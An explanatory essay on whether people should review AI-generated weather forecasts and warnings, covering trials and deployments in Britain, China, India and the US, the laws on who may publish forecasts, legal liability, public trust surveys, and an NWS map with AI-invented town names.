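In a six-week project with Amazon Web Services, the Met Office also tested whether AI could write the text of a forecast. It chose the Shipping Forecast, the radio bulletin for the seas around the British Isles, because the bulletin is short, follows a strict format and combines several sources of data.

The team trained Amazon's Nova model on bulletins that forecasters had written and issued, paired with output from the existing atmosphere and ocean models. A day of hourly maps is too much to give a language model directly, so in one version the team turned the maps into a video and trained Nova to write a bulletin from it. In the other, software first converted the data into text, and Nova wrote the bulletin from that.

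According to the Met Office, the text version matched 62% of the exact words human meteorologists used, and the video version matched 52%. The team still sees promise in the video method because it may be easier to extend to other products.

It is hard to know how good 62% is. The score drops if the AI writes "occasional rain" where the forecaster wrote "rain at times", though the difference is harmless. Writing "gale 8" for "severe gale 9" might get only one or two words wrong, but a skipper could sail because of it. The score also measures agreement with a forecaster, who may have been wrong about the sea. And because the weather data came from existing models, the trial tested how well AI writes forecasts, not how well it predicts the weather.

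The Met Office has no plans to use AI to generate the real Shipping Forecast. It hopes AI will eventually draft some of its text products so that meteorologists can spend their time where their expertise matters more.

How much time a draft bulletin would save depends on how thoroughly a meteorologist reviews it. Reading it could take a couple of minutes, but that wouldn't expose a wrong wind force in a well-formed sentence. To catch that error, the meteorologist would have to check the draft against the wind maps, which is a good part of the work the draft was supposed to save.

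### Warnings

Human review is most firmly established for warnings. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still write every official forecast and warning, although Hogsett told the National Weather Service that AI could help them sift through their data.

Even so, software can do much of the work of warning people. When Typhoon Dolphin struck Shanghai on August 9, 2026, the city's AI-powered system sent alerts to all 6,671 residential community committees at once. It also sent public alerts to 13 commercial platforms, including the map service Amap and the delivery company Meituan, to reach drivers and couriers. Transport authorities received forecasts on a one-kilometre grid, so they could judge how the wind would affect particular subway lines. City News Service's *AI to the Rescue as China Endures a Strong Summer Typhoon Season* attributes these details to the Shanghai Meteorological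 Bureau.

The bureau's figures cover how warnings were delivered but don't show who decided to issue them. A forecaster could decide to warn and let software work out who needs the message. Automating delivery saves time without replacing anyone's judgement, so an agency can do it whatever its view on forecaster review.

Fenghe, a newer kind of product from the China Meteorological Administration (CMA), uses AI to give the public travel and safety tips. If such a service answers questions as they come in, no forecaster can approve the answers first. Yet a tip to postpone a journey because of a typhoon is very close to a warning, and someone deciding whether to drive may not see the difference. The CMA says it will keep evaluating Fenghe through a standardised testing system, according to China Daily. In July 2026 it also released an open-source language model for weather services, which outside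 developers can build on, the Gulf Times reported.

### India's monsoon messages

More than 100 million Indian farmers time their planting by the monsoon, the long rainy season that begins around June. A farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. Farmers therefore benefit greatly from a good forecast of when continuous rain will begin, and they can act on it weeks ahead.

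In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare texted AI weather forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks before the rain and with weekly updates. It used m-Kisan, the government's messaging service for farmers, according to Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*, a news-agency report. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the ministry's partner at the University of Chicago, credits the ministry with leading the programme, so the sender was not India's national weather service.

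The Chicago group compared forecasting models before the season, with researchers it recruited from two Indian institutes and the University of California, Berkeley. They found that Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with machine learning, and ECMWF's AIFS were the best at predicting the monsoon. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes how the team then blended the two with the India Meteorological Department's historical rainfall records. The partners have not emphasized any review of each week's forecast before the ministry sent it.

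The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for the forecasts because it reached the southern state of Kerala on May 24, eight days early, and then stopped advancing northwards for about 20 days. The ministry says its forecasts correctly identified the pause. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* includes a map of a dry spell that the blend predicted 15 days ahead. Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics at the University of Chicago, estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. He gave the estimate to Precision Development, a partner organisation he co-founded.

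All of these judgements come from people involved in the programme, and they focus on one event in one season. A fuller test would compare the forecast date with the actual date in every area and include the farmers who got bad advice. Still, the pause was the kind of event that could have ruined farmers who planted early. A reviewer may not have helped, because someone who had just watched the monsoon arrive eight days early might well have doubted a forecast that it was about to stall for three weeks.

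The following year, in May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival for 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts. It updates the forecasts every Wednesday, and they cover up to four weeks ahead. The system defines the monsoon's arrival as the start of five days of continuous rain with no long dry spell in the next 30 days. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* reports that the science minister gave the model's error as four days. That figure would be more informative alongside the error from assuming the usual date for each block. Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level* reports that the department planned to send the forecasts through apps, text messages and local farm advisers.

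Delay is a poor reason to skip review here, since a full day of review would use less than 4% of a four-week lead. One person could hardly check 3,196 blocks every week, but a few monsoon specialists could look at the national map each Wednesday and judge whether the predicted advance made sense.

India's messages also show a weakness in the usual division between forecasts and warnings. Agencies seem to assign forecasters to review a product partly because of its name. A forecaster reviews a wind warning for one afternoon, but an agency can rely on tests done months earlier to release a monsoon forecast that affects a year's income.

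### Weather Lab and phone apps

The public can also get AI forecasts without going through an agency. In June 2025 Google opened Weather Lab, a website that shows live predictions from its experimental cyclone model. Google tells visitors that the models are still under development and the predictions are not official warnings, and it refers them to their national weather service for those.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center can leave a track from this model out of the official forecast if they decide it is wrong, but anyone can still see it on Weather Lab, so their review no longer controls what people see.

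In 2025 Google gave only selected testers an "expert mode" that showed cyclones that had not yet formed. *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025) explains that each small circle on the map stood for roughly a 2% chance of a cyclone. The idea for the mode came from a Hurricane Center forecaster, who told Google that much of the job involves storms at that stage. Forecasters know how to interpret a 2% chance, but people on social media could easily mistake the same circle for a prediction that a hurricane is coming.

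Unlike a website for storm enthusiasts, a phone app doesn't look like a research tool. Since November 2025 Google has used its WeatherNext 2 model for forecasts in its search engine and in the weather app on its Pixel phones.

### Who may publish a forecast?

In most Western countries, anyone may publish a weather forecast, good or bad, though American federal law makes it a crime to pass off a counterfeit forecast as the government's. China has much stricter rules on publishing forecasts.

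In July 2026, as Typhoon Bavi approached eastern China, bloggers who called themselves weather enthusiasts posted their own predictions, made with open-source AI models. One in Shandong province gave a "90 per cent chance" that the storm would move deep into the province (Peng, 2026, *As Typhoon Bavi nears, Chinese bloggers warned AI storm forecasts may be illegal*). Others sold single-location forecasts for about 10 yuan (a little over a dollar) each, the state radio station Voice of China (2026) reported in *网络博主发布AI台风预报，涉嫌违法*.

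Article 22 of China's Meteorology Law gives official weather stations the sole right to issue public forecasts and severe weather warnings. Offenders face an order to stop, a warning and a possible fine of up to 50,000 yuan. Media organisations may pass on official forecasts, but they must use the latest version, name the station and the time of issue, and leave the content and conclusions unchanged, according to the Xinyang government's *《公众气象服务规范》信阳市地方标准编制说明* (2025).

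The law leaves some room for discussion. Li Lei, a law professor interviewed by Voice of China, said that bloggers who only analyse weather data have done nothing wrong but may break the law once they publish a forecast. Huang Xiang, of Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, distinguished forecasts for the public from services for individual clients. He thought the bloggers' posts were public forecasts and that the platforms should restrict them. Li's distinction could be very fine in practice. "The AI model's track crosses Shandong" might count as analysis, while "the typhoon will cross Shandong" might count as a forecast.

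It's also unclear whether China's meteorology law applies to foreign websites. The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国气象法（2016年修订）* (2016) covers forecasting within China and the waters under its jurisdiction. A site such as Weather Lab, which a foreign company runs from abroad, doesn't obviously fit that description, even if it shows a typhoon heading for Shanghai.

China added rules specifically for AI in 2025. The CMA and the country's internet regulator issued them on April 23, and they took effect on June 1. A CMA notice on the UN agency's website, WMO's *Measures for AI Meteorological Application Services of China promulgated*, calls them the first such legal standard in any WMO member. The agency's chief engineer, Pan (2025), in *AI + Meteorology*, set out the main duties of companies and other organisations that provide AI weather services:

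- file a record of the service with the provincial weather authority;
- obtain weather data legally, with labels that give their source and any limits on their use;
- register algorithms and carry out security assessments as national rules require;
- label AI-generated products as such;
- when giving forecasts and warnings to the public, pass on those from official stations.

Providers must also have management systems, technical safeguards and a formal channel for complaints, according to MLex's *China issues rules for AI-based meteorological-app services* (2025). Liu's *Measures for AI meteorological application services of China promulgated* also lists a duty of "information dissemination review". This sounds like a check on content before release, but Liu doesn't say a meteorologist must do it, so a software filter might be enough.

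Pan says regulation depends on risk, with strict rules for disaster forecasting and light ones for products like tourism weather apps. He defends the "single-voice principle", under which the public hears one official forecast, as protection against exaggerated messages and decisions nobody is accountable for.

Under Article 22, China regulates who may publish a forecast and leaves the publisher to decide how much to check it. An official station could publish an AI forecast that nobody had read and still comply with the article, while a retired typhoon specialist who carefully checked the same forecast and posted it online might be breaking the law.

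Technical standards can also discourage apps from improving on the official forecast. *新媒体（APP）气象服务质量评价技术规范*, a Shenzhen government specification, sets out how to score weather apps, which over 70% of the Chinese public used for weather information, according to a 2023 survey. Consistency of content, measured on three-day forecasts of weather and temperature, carries 35% of the marks for routine service. An app that replaced an official maximum of 31°C with an AI forecast of 34°C would presumably lose marks even if the temperature reached 34°C.

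Japan comes closer to requiring human review. Under its Meteorological Service Act, a company needs the Japan Meteorological Agency's permission to run a forecasting business, and must have certified forecasters make its weather predictions. Only the agency may issue weather warnings. The certification requirement ensures that a qualified person is responsible for the forecast, but doesn't set how long that person must spend reviewing it.

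Hong Kong has so far rejected the mainland's approach. Leung Wing-mo, a former assistant director of the Observatory, told 聂 that it is good for more people to follow the weather, and that the public can treat baseless storm predictions as a joke. Judy Chan, who chairs the legislature's environment panel, also saw no need for a law but wanted the government to publicise official information more actively.

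### Practice compared

| Body | Product | Does a person review it before release? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS open data | No | ECMWF, 2026 |
| Hong Kong Observatory | AI model output on its public page | Apparently not | 聂, July 2026 |
| US National Hurricane Center | Official forecasts and warnings | Yes, forecasters write them | National Weather Service, 2026 |
| Met Office | Forecasts and guidance | Yes, and none come from AI-only models | Met Office, 2026 |
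| Met Office | AI-drafted Shipping Forecast | Trial only, never released as a forecast | Met Office, undated |
| Shanghai Meteorological Bureau | Typhoon alerts from its AI-powered system | Not stated | City News Service, August 2026 |
| China Meteorological Administration | Fenghe travel and safety tips | Not stated; the agency tests the system as a whole | China Daily, October 2025 |
| Indian agriculture ministry | Monsoon text messages | Researchers tested the models; no weekly review reported | University of Chicago, 2025 |
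| India Meteorological Department | Block-level monsoon forecasts | Not stated | Business Standard, May 2026 |
| Google | Weather Lab cyclone predictions | None reported | Meares, August 2025 |

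## Who answers for a wrong AI forecast?

An agency can answer for a warning its staff never reviewed. In 2013, Japan's earthquake system wrongly warned of violent shaking around Nara. No person had approved the alert, but the Japan Meteorological Agency apologised for it. Whether an apology is enough depends on what people mean by accountability. They may want someone who can explain the forecast, someone who had the authority to change it, or someone who bears the consequences when it is wrong.

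Review gives a forecaster the authority to change or withhold an AI forecast. It also supplies part of the explanation when a forecast is wrong. The forecaster can't say why GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters produced a wind of 25 metres per second, but can say that the forecast matched the buoy readings and not the physics-based model. Review does little about the consequences. If the wind reaches 35 metres per second, the harbour is still damaged and the agency still gets the complaints.

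A signature under an unexamined forecast provides much less accountability than one under a forecast the signer has reviewed. People know where to complain, but the signer didn't use the authority they had and can explain only that the model produced the number. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of software for reviewing scientific literature, warns that a checkpoint people click through gives the appearance of oversight without its substance. After a short session with the software, 22 of the study's 63 participants rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5. The Association of Certified Meteorologists' *ACM AI position statement* lets expert witnesses use machine learning only if the final conclusions are fully attributable to the professional. The statement covers consulting and court testimony, but someone who signed a daily forecast without reading it would fail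 the same test.

One person may also be able to explain a wrong forecast, another to change it, and a third may suffer from it. With the sailing app built on ECMWF's open data, ECMWF's scientists can explain why AIFS tends to underestimate peak winds. The app's developer can change the number on the screen but may know nothing about storms, and the sailor bears the consequences if the number is wrong.

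*Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in Europe. Public centres such as ECMWF run AI on their own computers under their own quality rules. Private firms that turn public data into advice mostly rent their models and computing from a few large, mainly American companies, and no public authority audits that part of the chain.

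### Brown v. United States

Tupper's remark that "you can't take AI to court" implies that you can sue a human forecaster. People in the United States have done so, but nearly all of them have lost.

On Friday, November 21, 1980, the lobster boats *Sea Fever* and *Fairwind* left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank after the National Weather Service forecast good weather. By the time the service broadcast a gale warning at 5 a.m. on Saturday, the boats were already in the gale, and the wind direction kept them from turning back. The warning predicted winds of 30 to 40 knots, but the *Sea Fever* met winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. The *Fairwind* sank, and three of her crew died. The storm swept Gary Brown off the *Sea Fever*, and he drowned.

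A government weather buoy on Georges Bank had been giving erratic wind readings since September, so forecasters no longer received them. Two possible replacements had drifted away. One was lost, and the government recovered the other but didn't expect to have it ready until January. Brown's widow, Honour Brown, and two other plaintiffs argued that good readings would have let forecasters predict the storm in time. The trial court agreed and awarded $1.25 million, according to *Someone to Blame* (Klein, 2003). The court reasoned that the government knew fishermen relied on its forecasts, so it had to take reasonable care to maintain the system behind them.

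In *Honour Brown v. United States* (1986), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the award. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that leaving the buoy unrepaired was unreasonable. The plaintiffs still lost, because people can sue the American government only where it has consented, and it has not consented to lawsuits over "discretionary functions", which are decisions that call for judgement about policy or resources. This exception applies even when an agency judges badly.

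The appeals court said the trial court's reasoning about reliance would apply too broadly. Governments provide every service for somebody to use, so if use alone created a duty of care, the exception would protect almost nothing. Judges who could order the government to provide a better buoy could also order it to provide more computers or staff.

The court contrasted the case with *Indian Towing* (1955), in which the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go out while an official list still showed it as working. The government had created that danger by misstating a fact, whereas in Brown's case it "did not create the weather". The judges also worried that, because forecasts often fail, the cost to the public would be "both unlimited and intolerable" if even a small share of the people harmed could find a persuasive expert.

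The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987. Two justices dissented, noting in *Brown v. United States* (1987) that other appeals courts did not accept that the exception covers decisions about resources. Later forecast cases have still mostly followed *Brown*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Aviation Underwriters Inc. v. United States* cites a 2001 ruling that protected the Weather Service after it failed to warn of riptides. In a case about air turbulence, the plaintiffs pointed to a directive that an advisory to pilots "will be issued" when forecasters expect severe turbulence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the trial court held that forecasters still had protected discretion in deciding whether to expect severe turbulence.

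No reported case seems to involve an AI forecast. Under *Brown*, a claim that the Weather Service should have had a forecaster check an AI forecast would probably fail, because staffing a review desk is a decision about resources, much like repairing a buoy. The service would probably also avoid liability if a forecaster reviewed a good AI forecast and made it worse. American liability law therefore gives the agency little reason either to keep review or to drop it.

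The agency would have a weaker defense if it broke a firm promise, for example by telling the public that a forecaster had checked every warning when nobody had. That would be a false statement about the present, like the dark lighthouse on the official list. But Klein notes that the government hasn't consented to lawsuits for misrepresentation either, so the plaintiffs might lose for that reason instead.

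Publishing forecast errors can hold an agency accountable, as courts can. The Hurricane Center publishes its own errors every year, so the public could learn without a lawsuit that DeepMind's model had beaten its track forecasts.

### Companies and their clients

Private forecasters have no such immunity, but a Florida court dismissed a $10 million claim against The Weather Channel by the estate of Charles Cobb. Cobb drowned in June 1997 after a storm threw him from a boat, a day after he watched a forecast that mentioned no bad weather. The court held that a broadcaster does not owe a duty to everyone who watches, that liability would discourage free speech, and that Cobb had no contract with the channel. An American who sues over a wrong forecast from a free weather app might lose for much the same reasons.

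Paying clients have a better chance of winning a claim. Klein and Pielke (2002), in *Bad Weather?*, found no published decision on a client's claim over an inaccurate forecast, but expected courts to apply the usual standard for professionals. The forecaster would have to use methods that recognised forecasters widely accept, and a wrong forecast alone would not prove negligence. The paper cites examples of what might prove it from the attorney and physicist Ronald Standler, including failure to warn of known hazards and the use of untested software with serious errors. Releasing a new AI model without testing it on past storms comes close to the second example.

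Under this standard, the legal importance of forecaster review depends on what other forecasters do. If most firms that sell wind forecasts to ports have a meteorologist look at each storm, a firm that skips this step is taking a legal risk. If most of them release forecasts automatically in ten years' time, skipping it may be ordinary practice. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists questions that a negligence case in England may raise, including whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. As the title suggests, a professional might also have to justify ignoring a good AI tool. For example, a private forecaster who had overruled DeepMind's track for Hurricane Isaias would have had to explain why.

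A contract can settle more directly who is liable. Baum, who writes on weather and the law, mentions a company that a court held liable for failing to supply forecasts and warnings its contract specified. A firm that promises clients that a meteorologist will check its forecasts, and doesn't have one do so, could presumably be liable even if its AI model was excellent. Klein and Pielke advise firms to buy insurance, say plainly that forecasting is inexact, and keep their advertising in line with their measured accuracy.

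English law takes a similar approach to AI in general. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms treats negligence as the usual basis for a claim when there is no contract, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. The AI itself can't be a defendant because it has no legal personality.

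Deka Chambers adds that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the fault hard to predict. This defence would work better for a new kind of error than for a familiar one. ECMWF publishes lists of AIFS's known faults, and researchers have documented that it underestimates peak winds, so a firm that sold its peak wind forecasts uncorrected would have difficulty arguing that the error was hard to predict.

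Ashurst reports that the European Union has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive. Larosa and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act is unclear about how to classify climate services, products that turn climate information into advice for decisions.

### One official voice

The World Meteorological Organization addresses accountability through its "Single Authoritative Voice" principle, under which each country's national weather service is the only official source of public safety warnings. It restated the principle after a meeting with technology companies and researchers (WMO, 2025).

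The main reason is that conflicting warnings delay people's response. WMO's *Communicating for Life-saving Action* warns that under a patchwork of alert systems, some people miss alerts meant for them and others get confusing messages that they can't easily confirm. A family that receives an evacuation order, then sees an app showing the storm 100 kilometres away, may well check a third source before preparing to leave.

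Freely available AI forecasts make this principle harder to uphold. The WMO welcomes the low cost of running an AI model because it helps poorer countries' weather services, but everyone else benefits from the same low cost. After the June 2025 meeting, the organisation acknowledged that AI systems that handle both the prediction and the decision to act "may conflict with" the principle of a single voice.

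Concern about conflicting forecasts predates AI. Earlier WMO guidance said that the internet made it both harder and easier to maintain a single official voice. Unlike a website that repeats the official forecast, an AI model produces a new one that may contradict it.

*Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) presents an early-warning system built on AI weather models and states that such models do not replace national agencies. It does not claim that the system is more accurate than operational systems, but adds that it "inherits a model lineage that has independently surpassed" their accuracy. The disclaimer about national agencies does not help someone who gets a flood alert from such a system, hears nothing from the national service, and has to decide which to believe.

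AI can also strengthen the role of national weather services as the official source of forecasts. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* describes a WMO pilot project in Malawi that lets the country's own forecasters run a Norwegian AI model and compare its output with their existing forecasts. At the 2025 meeting, speakers from Google, Microsoft and AccuWeather said they wanted to work with national services rather than compete with them.

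An official forecast can be less accurate than an AI model's. In the Atlantic in 2025, the Hurricane Center's track forecasts were worse, on average, than those from DeepMind's model up to three days ahead. But an agency can use a model's forecast and remain the single source of official warnings. The center's forecasters followed DeepMind's track closely for Isaias and still issued a single set of warnings.

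A national service could release every warning automatically and still be the only one issuing them, so a single official source of warnings does not strictly require a human check. The WMO asks for both a single source and human review, saying that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and interpreting its uncertainty.

### What people say they trust, and what they do

The Met Office's 2026 survey asked more than 6,000 British adults how confident they would be using different kinds of forecast for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought each kind was for daily and severe weather. Around 80% said they would be confident using physics-based forecasts, compared with around 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, and about 45% thought AI forecasts would be.

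Part of that second gap comes from people not knowing how accurate AI forecasts would be, rather than distrusting them. The Met Office reports that around a fifth of respondents said they didn't know, compared with less than 1% for physics-based forecasts. Leaving out the "don't knows" raises the AI figure to about 56% and the physics-based one to about 79%, which shrinks the gap from 33 points to 23. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since most people have had no direct experience of AI forecasts. The agency plans to repeat the survey.

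After the Met Office's red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, 96% of people surveyed in the area knew about it and 97% of those said they had acted on it, or about 93% of everyone surveyed. That is higher than the 80% who express confidence in physics-based forecasts, but the surveys asked different questions, and drinking more water on a hot day is much easier than leaving home before a hurricane. This was also an official warning from an agency that doesn't yet rely on AI-only models, so the survey can't show how many people would have acted on an AI forecast.

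Bitterman's *Preliminary analysis of AI quesions from WW25* reports a survey of about 1,240 people about the use of AI for weather tasks. One respondent thought AI warnings needed much more testing and said they "need to be vetted by experts before announcing". Another valued AI because it could update forecasts if the wind suddenly changed. These are selected comments, so they don't show how common either view is.

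An experiment outside weather forecasting tested whether a human's involvement raises trust. *Label Over Logic* (2026) varied what readers were told about the source of a comment and measured how much they trusted the commenter:

| Label | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 |
| Human + AI | 3.39 |
| AI + human | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.93 |
| No source given | 2.83 |

Adding a human after the AI raised trust by only 0.13, and the margins of error overlap. Putting the human first raised trust more. If forecasts work the same way, "written by a forecaster with AI" would reassure people more than "AI forecast, checked by a forecaster". An agency could also gain that trust by changing only the label, which is a good reason not to judge review by how much it reassures people.

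### The map with invented towns

On Saturday, January 3, 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild" and placed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the area of stronger gusts. Neither town exists. Mellen (2026) reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the agency confirmed a local office had used AI to create the base map, the background for the forecast. The office deleted the post on Monday, the day The Washington Post asked about it.

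An image generator had invented the place names in the picture, and nothing suggests that the wind forecast itself was wrong. AIGFS, which the agency had put into operation less than three weeks earlier, is a different kind of software. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Post that such errors could still make people distrust other forms of AI.

Someone had to post the map, so a person probably had the chance to stop it. Anyone who knew the area and read the names could have caught the error in seconds, and a 10% chance of high winds was not too urgent for that check. Having a person in the process didn't prevent the error because that person didn't examine the names.

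John Sokich, who worked at the National Weather Service for 45 years, said its policy is to label experimental products and that he thought the missing label was "just an oversight". *From Binary to Bilingual* (2025) explains that the service does label its AI translations and warns readers that they may contain errors. The Missoula office replaced its map with one that had fewer mistakes but still looked AI-generated, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.
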